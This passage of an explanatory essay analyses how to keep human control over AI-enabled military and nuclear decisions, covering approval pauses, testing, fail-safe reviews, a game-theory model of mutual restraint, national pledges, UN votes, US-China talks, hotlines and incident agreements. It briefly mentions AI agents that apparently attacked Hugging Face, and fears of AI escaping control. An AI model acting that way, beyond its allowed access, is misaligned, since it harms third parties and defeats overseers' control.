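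If an approval button works only after five seconds, and the records show nearly every operator pressing it between 5.0 and 5.5 seconds, operators are probably waiting for the button instead of examining the target. A refusal rate close to zero also suggests this, but doesn't prove it, because the recommendations may all have been right. The inspector therefore also needs to know how many recommendations were wrong.

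An enemy can exploit a pause once it learns what triggers it. It might send cheap decoys until the pause locks a ship's offensive weapons, then launch the real attack. If pauses repeatedly occur shortly before serious attacks, the enemy has probably learned the trigger. Varying the length of the pause and exempting interceptors from it both make it harder to exploit.

A weapon that needs human approval can become unusable when it loses communications, so an enemy could disable it by jamming its radio. In Ukraine both sides have responded to jamming by fitting some drones with software that can finish an attack after the link fails. The drones remain useful, but jamming then removes the human from the loop. A designer has to choose a fallback for each action. For example, interceptors might carry on, a drone might return home, and a strike might be cancelled. The warning sign is a rise in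 aborted missions followed by requests from commanders to change the fallback.

| Mechanism | What it mainly stops | A likely failure | What an inspector would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | The second person just follows the first | No queries or refusals, even in exercises |
| Coded lock | Use without orders | Crews keep the code on hand or choose a trivial one | Unlocking that takes no time at all |
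| Limits on area, time and target | Attacks far from what the commander considered | Limits grow until they exclude little | Larger areas and longer missions each month |
| Hold with an abort default | Action without approval | Jamming freezes the weapon | Aborts that coincide with lost links |
| Minimum time | Instant approval | Waivers, or a machine's label that avoids the rule | A rising share of exempt attacks |
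| Circuit breaker | A growing automated exchange | The enemy triggers it, or both sides rush to fire first | Bursts of fire just below the limit |

### Testing a pause

Testers can plant false alarms to check whether a pause works, but they need many of them. If a crew rejects all 30 false alarms in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 10 percent, because a crew that fails one time in ten has about a 4 percent chance of rejecting them all. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes roughly 300 rejections in a row.

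Testers must also count wrong refusals, which were common among the West Point cadets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) covers interviews, panels and a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command. One of its most pronounced findings was how far participants discounted information from AI tools. A pause won't help people who have already decided to ignore or obey the machine.

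Measuring how long officers take to decide can be more informative than knowing how long the rules allow. Testers could randomly give crews holds of 5, 10, 20 and 60 seconds and record when each officer decides and whether the decision is right. If accuracy is no better at 60 seconds than at 20, the extra 40 seconds help only if new sensor data arrives during them. If officers given a minute still decide after four seconds, the problem lies in their training or incentives, and a longer hold is unlikely to fix it.

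The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also recommends testing for deliberate deception by an adversary and for changes in the model's performance over time. Participants in the February 2026 roundtable wanted to evaluate people and machine as a team, because AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at similar ones. Testers should also cut the communications links, to check that strikes lapse and interceptors keep operating.

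Realistic tests can be mistaken for real attacks, as happened when simulated data caused the November 1979 alarm. Crews who know they are in an exercise may refuse more readily than they would in war, but if they don't know, somebody may act on a planted alarm. Separate equipment that cannot send a real order reduces that danger, but it also makes it easier for crews to guess that the alarm is a test.

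### Fail-safe reviews and the Firebreaks project

Testing a single pause on its own can miss dangers that arise when systems interact. A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, intended to reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s and afterwards fitted its missile submarines with a lock that needs a code from outside the vessel. Congress ordered another review in the defence law for 2022, covering nuclear weapons, their command system and the sensors that warn of an attack.

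In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that cover AI. In it, Isabelle Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that testing can validate them and that human judgement remains central. AI may undermine all three assumptions. It also enters nuclear weapons systems through intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, which a review of the launch system alone would miss.

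The 2025 defence law's principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions addresses only part of this problem, because a president could act on a false AI assessment and still satisfy it. Reviewers would also need to trace each piece of information in a president's briefing back to its source and check whether anyone had time to question it before it reached the president.

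They would also have to look for what the Federation of American Scientists calls function creep. A program that finds faulty sensors might later rank warnings by urgency, and then recommend a response, without anyone having approved it for that role. The federation proposes a "firebreak", a point beyond which a tool cannot take on a riskier function without new review, testing and authorisation. Kimball uses the same word for an automated barrier in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants independent audits and regular reports from military officials.

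The Arms Control Association, which Kimball heads, is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network on a project named after this idea, *Firebreaks*. According to the network's project page, the work will produce a "comprehensive menu of specific options" for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations, but the page listed none as of April 2026. The partners plan to assess the options for the United States through tabletop exercises and other feedback, then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether the same options would work in those countries.

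## Getting adversaries to slow down together

A government that builds pauses into its forces may worry that its rivals won't do the same. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to keep their forces fast or slow. Each scores 4 if both are slow, but only 2 if both are fast, because both then risk an accidental war. If only one is slow, it scores 0, and the choice depends mostly on what the fast side scores in that case.

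| Own score | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Own forces are slow | 4 | 0 |
| Own forces are fast | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If speed is worth 5 against a slow rival, each side does better by being fast whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival is slow, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival is fast. Both sides therefore choose speed and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had been slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be slow would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

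If speed against a slow rival scores only 3, the better choice depends on what each side expects the other to do. Let r be the chance that the rival is slow. Slowness scores 4r on average, while speed scores 3r + 2(1 − r), or r + 2. Slowness is better when r is above two-thirds, so a leader who is 70 percent sure that the rival is slow should slow down, but one who is only 60 percent sure should not. In this case, promises and evidence can change a leader's choice by raising that confidence from 60 percent to 70.

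An agreement therefore depends on first reducing the reward for speed. Forces that would survive an attack do this by leaving a first strike less to achieve. They also improve the position of a slow side caught by a fast one. If a is what speed pays against a slow rival, and b is what slowness pays against a fast one, then, as long as a is below 4 and b below 2, slowness is better when

chance that the rival is slow > (2 − b) ÷ (6 − a − b)

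| Situation | a | b | How sure a leader must be that the rival is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first pays well | 5 | 0 | No degree of certainty is enough |
| Striking first pays less | 3 | 0 | 67% |
| Striking first pays little | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| A slow side can absorb some of an attack | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| A slow side can absorb most of an attack | 3 | 2.5 | Slowness is better whatever the rival does |

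The scores are invented, and two governments may score the same situation differently. If one thinks its software is far ahead, it may put the reward for speed at 5 while the other puts it at 3. The first will then choose speed, and so will the second if it realises this.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should control nuclear weapons or decisions about their use. The Arms Control Association's collection of these statements includes none from Israel or North Korea. The wording differs mainly in how much of the process people should control.

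| Statement | What people should control | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
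| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not expressly |
| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Pakistan, in a statement to the UN | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Not expressly |

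France's 2026 report referred back to the 2022 promise. The 2022 wording is the most demanding because it covers informing a leader as well as carrying out the order. If software alone judged that an attack was under way and a president then chose to launch, the United States would arguably have broken the 2022 promise, but it would have kept the one Biden made with Xi.

Agreeing on a common text would be harder than the similar phrases suggest. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", but Russia told the UN in 2024 that it did not want the term in international agreements because international law does not define it. The United States also dropped its own wording from a declaration on military AI. According to Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the first draft in 2023 included the 2022 promise, but the published version leaves it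 out.

No statement in the table sets a minimum time for the person in control to decide. Suppose software combines the satellite and radar data, an officer looks at the result for ten seconds, and a president then has 90 seconds to choose. The government could claim to have kept even the 2022 promise, because humans took part in informing, making and carrying out the decision, but none of them would have been deciding at human pace.

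Governments could also make a promise about time, for example that none of them would keep a plan requiring its leader to decide within an hour of a warning. An hour is longer than a ballistic missile's flight, so the United States and Russia would have to give up plans to launch their silo missiles before incoming missiles hit. That may be why no such promise exists. By contrast, a government that never meant to let a machine launch can promise to keep a human in the loop with little change to its plans.

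### Votes and conferences

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Mexico had proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

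Four governments that had promised human control thus voted against a resolution demanding it. But the resolution goes further than their promises, since it covers whole command and communications systems and treats human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are abolished. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will put human control into practice. The four governments may have objected to any of these provisions, or to taking instructions from the Assembly at all.

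The United States voted against a second resolution, on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. It said it feared a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, though it had supported a similar text a year earlier. The second resolution led to informal talks in 2026, which Kimball calls inconclusive. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so their main effect is to show which states are willing to be associated with a rule.

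The conferences of 2026 achieved little more. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed outcome, for the third time running. Kimball writes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty had insisted on removing passages that would have committed them to negotiate on disarmament. The United States, Russia and China did not support a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the third in a series that began in The Hague in 2023.

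In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to begin negotiating rules on machines that can kill without human control. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that after a week the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and several meetings were cancelled because Russia objected over procedure.

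Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but most of them do not expect to gain much from fast autonomous weapons. The countries that objected were those that do expect to gain. The incentive model predicts this split fairly well. An agreement without the objectors would slow down only countries that were already slow.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have talked about AI since 2023, with uneven results. A large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss the danger of AI systems escaping control. The Chinese delegates treated that danger as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American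 proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. In September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the administration's term for talks on AI, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. American officials also announced plans for a line for the two governments to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

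On 10 or 11 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the line as something the two countries "are establishing", according to a paraphrase in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua was vaguer, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains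 the agreement.

If Bessent's account is right, the agreement is broader than the 2024 one because it also covers conventional operations. But neither leader has publicly defined "major", and the first steps of the imaginary clash in the strait would hardly have counted as major. The agreement also sets no minimum time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machines unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people.

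The incident line needs a threshold for sending a warning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Officials could stop reading warnings closely if a low threshold produced too many of them, but with a high threshold most warnings would arrive after the damage.

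A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI took days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. An incident line would therefore be more useful if the victim could ask, "Is this yours?", and the other side had to investigate and answer within an agreed time. Officials may find it easier to answer such a question than to fulfil a duty to confess, because the victim has already noticed the attack.

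### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a tougher message arrived before they had answered it. The following year, the two countries set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow that carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate them properly and think before replying.

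The link was most useful for explaining acts that might look threatening. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. American aircraft took off from a carrier to help, and President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow where they were going and why. Without his message, Soviet officers might have thought the aircraft were about to join the war.

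A hotline cannot make an adversary tell the truth or answer a call. President Carter used the link with Moscow in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, answered that the Afghan government had invited his troops. Carter said publicly that this was false. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

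India and Pakistan have a military hotline, but India reportedly did not use it after the accidental BrahMos launch in 2022. On 10 May 2025, Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3.35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Some fighting continued after that, but the call gave both armies 85 minutes to pass on the order.

If each side takes ten minutes to draft, translate and approve a hotline message, one question and its answer take 20 minutes. On the earlier figures, a president who wants to launch silo missiles before incoming missiles hit them has 10 to 17 minutes for the whole decision, so the answer would come too late. A president who can wait until after the impact has time to ask several questions. A hotline therefore lets leaders use the time that their forces and plans already allow.

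### Launch notifications

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to specify the launch and impact areas. Officers exchange these notices through centres in both capitals that are staffed around the clock. Russia kept the arrangement when it suspended New START in 2023. A Russian spokesman said an automatic notice had also gone to Washington 30 minutes before an Oreshnik missile struck Dnipro in November 2024, and the Pentagon confirmed a brief warning. So the system continued to work while the two countries were on opposite sides of a war.

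Advance notice of a missile test saves time by making an alarm weaker evidence of an attack. In the earlier example, a satellite alarm raised the odds of an attack a hundredfold because such alarms are rare in peacetime. If Russia has announced a test for that hour and place, the satellite will raise an alarm whether or not an attack is coming, so the odds hardly change and nobody needs to wake the president. A second missile, or one heading away from the announced area, would still be strong evidence of an attack, so an attacker could not conceal much with a false notice.

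But the notice has to reach the people watching the screens, which Norway's failed to do in 1995. China has an agreement with Russia on launch notices but none with the United States. States cannot give advance notice of an accidental launch, so they would need a duty to report one at once, within a specified number of minutes.

### Rules for ships and drones

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and sometimes collided. Aircraft flew low over ships, whose crews could not tell a stunt from an attack. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other and to signal what they were doing. It banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

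The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, although relations had also improved for other reasons when it began. It worked partly because the two navies met repeatedly. A captain who broke the rules knew that the other side could soon do the same, and that his admiral would have to answer for it at the annual meeting. But the agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to sail there.

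Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model in their 2021 paper *AI and International Stability*. The agreement would set rules of behaviour for uncrewed ships and aircraft that meet in international waters and airspace, and give armed forces a way to consult when something goes wrong. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that others could recognise them, and keeping them out of some areas. No rivals have adopted such an agreement.

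Three invented rules show how it could have changed the clash in the strait. Each uncrewed craft must broadcast its nationality and report any navigation fault. A boat that meets one must hail it and wait 60 seconds before jamming it. If a side loses an uncrewed craft, its software may not fire back without a person's approval. Under the first two rules, B's boat would have received a report that the drone was lost and probably left it alone. If the boat had jammed the drone anyway, the third rule would have stopped A's software from launching the missile that started the battle.

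Software would need more exact rules than captains do. The 1972 agreement could call for caution and leave the distance to a captain's judgement, but a programmer has to specify metres and seconds. Exact numbers make the rules easier to test before deployment, and the two sides could run them against each other in a simulation without revealing how their weapons find targets. But an opponent would also know exactly how close it may come. If the rule begins at 500 metres, the opponent could send boats to 501 metres every day, so the agreement would need something like the navies' annual meeting to deal with behaviour that is legal but threatening.

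Incidents involving uncrewed craft have so far left leaders time to respond. In December 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke the next day. Nobody died in either incident, and people decided how to respond. Rivals might find it easiest to agree to preserve those two conditions by keeping drones away from crewed ships and requiring a person's approval before firing back.

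### Checking a promise to be slow

Arms control inspectors have usually checked physical things. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by detecting neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept, and methods for examining the inside of an AI model are not yet good enough to provide one.

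A delay written in software is especially hard to check. Suppose a country shows inspectors a command system that holds every launch order for ten minutes before passing it on. The inspectors can read the code and time the delay, but they cannot be sure that the same code will be running next week. An engineer could remove the delay in seconds, and satellites could not detect the change. Governments would also refuse to let a rival study their real launch software, because anyone who understood it could look for ways to attack it.

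Rivals can watch the things around the software much more easily.

| Promise | What a rival could observe | How quickly the owner could go back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Software holds a launch order for ten minutes | Nothing from outside | Seconds |
| A person approves each strike | Perhaps a rate of fire too high for any person | Seconds |
| Warheads stay in storage | Trucks, cranes and guards | Days or weeks |
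| Missile submarines stay far from the rival's coast | Occasional sonar contacts | Days |
| Forces do not practise launch on warning | The pattern of exercises over several years | Months, to retrain crews |
| Armed drones stay 5 km from the rival's | Their position at every encounter | Minutes, but in plain view |

Promises that take many visible steps to break are the easiest to check. If a country must drive warheads to 100 silos to break its promise, and a rival has only a 5 percent chance of spotting each journey, the chance that it spots at least one is over 99 percent. If breaking the promise takes only a single software change, a 5 percent chance of detecting that change is the rival's only chance. A treaty meant to give leaders an hour to decide should therefore probably limit the deployments that make an hour impossible, such as submarines near a rival's coast or missiles with short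 flight times, and leave out software. These limits would not stop a leader with plenty of time from choosing to hurry.

Kimball proposes a different kind of physical limit, keeping AI that helps with early warning disconnected from the systems that launch weapons. Inspectors could in principle confirm that no cable connects them, but they would need to enter some of the most secret rooms in a country. He also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to an international group of experts on the AI in their command systems. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and point to confidence-building measures, in which states reduce risk by being open with each other. For example, a government could tell its rivals how long its leaders had to decide in recent exercises. It might lie, but its own officials would at least have to measure that time.

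Checking does not have to be perfect if rivals expect to deal with each other for a long time. In the version of the model where speed has a payoff of 5, a side that cheats gains 1 point a year over honest slowness until its rival finds out. After that it loses 2 points a year, because both sides are then fast for good. If the rivalry has a 90 percent chance of continuing each year, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than ten years. At 60 percent, just over two years is enough. A leader who thinks a war will settle the rivalry this week has no later punishment to fear. Agreements that hold through decades of peace may therefore fail in the crises that governments wrote them for.

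### Cheating, refusal and acting alone

Sceptics can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. The convention had no inspections, and a promise to build delays into software would be at least as easy to break. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, and that AI changes so quickly that a negotiated limit could be out of date by the time anyone signs it.

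A rival may also have good reasons to refuse. China could suspect that a limit on speed would preserve the American lead, as Sullivan found. The commander of US nuclear forces said in 2024 that advanced AI gives "decision advantage". A weaker country may want its opponent to fear that it will act hastily, and an agreement to slow down would reduce that fear. Pakistan's conventional forces are smaller than India's, and India might feel freer to attack if it were certain that Pakistani leaders would always wait a day before using nuclear weapons.

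These arguments are strong against any agreement whose value depends entirely on the other side keeping it, but much weaker against restraints that benefit a country even if its rival cheats. In the last row of the table of incentives, slowness scores higher than speed against both a slow rival (4 to 3) and a fast one (2.5 to 2), so the country doesn't need to trust or inspect its rival. A country with submarines that nobody can find is plausibly in this position, because giving up launch on warning protects it from acting on a false alarm whatever its rival does.

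Other measures also work when only one side adopts them. A government can announce its missile tests, review its own command systems for dangerous faults, or make a strike drone abort when nobody approves the attack. It can bar its own boats from firing back at a jammer without permission, which would have ended the clash in the strait after the loss of one cheap drone. Announcing a measure can also prompt the other side to reciprocate, as when Gorbachev answered Bush's reductions within eight days in 1991.

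Sceptics can fairly ask why governments have not already taken all these steps if the benefits are so large. Habit and rivalry between armed services may be partly responsible, but officials may also score the outcomes differently. Someone who doubts that the submarines will stay hidden, or who thinks a president known to wait would tempt an enemy, will score being slow against a fast rival well below 2.5. The dispute is then about the submarines and the enemy's likely reaction, on which governments can gather evidence, rather than about whether the rival can be trusted.

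A side can do less on its own when being slow would mean heavy losses. If a navy makes its drones wait 60 seconds before acting while a rival's swarm is 300 metres away, it might lose them all in that time. It could move them back first, but if both sides claim the same water, moving back may look like giving it up. Both sides would then need to withdraw together, and each could watch the other do it.
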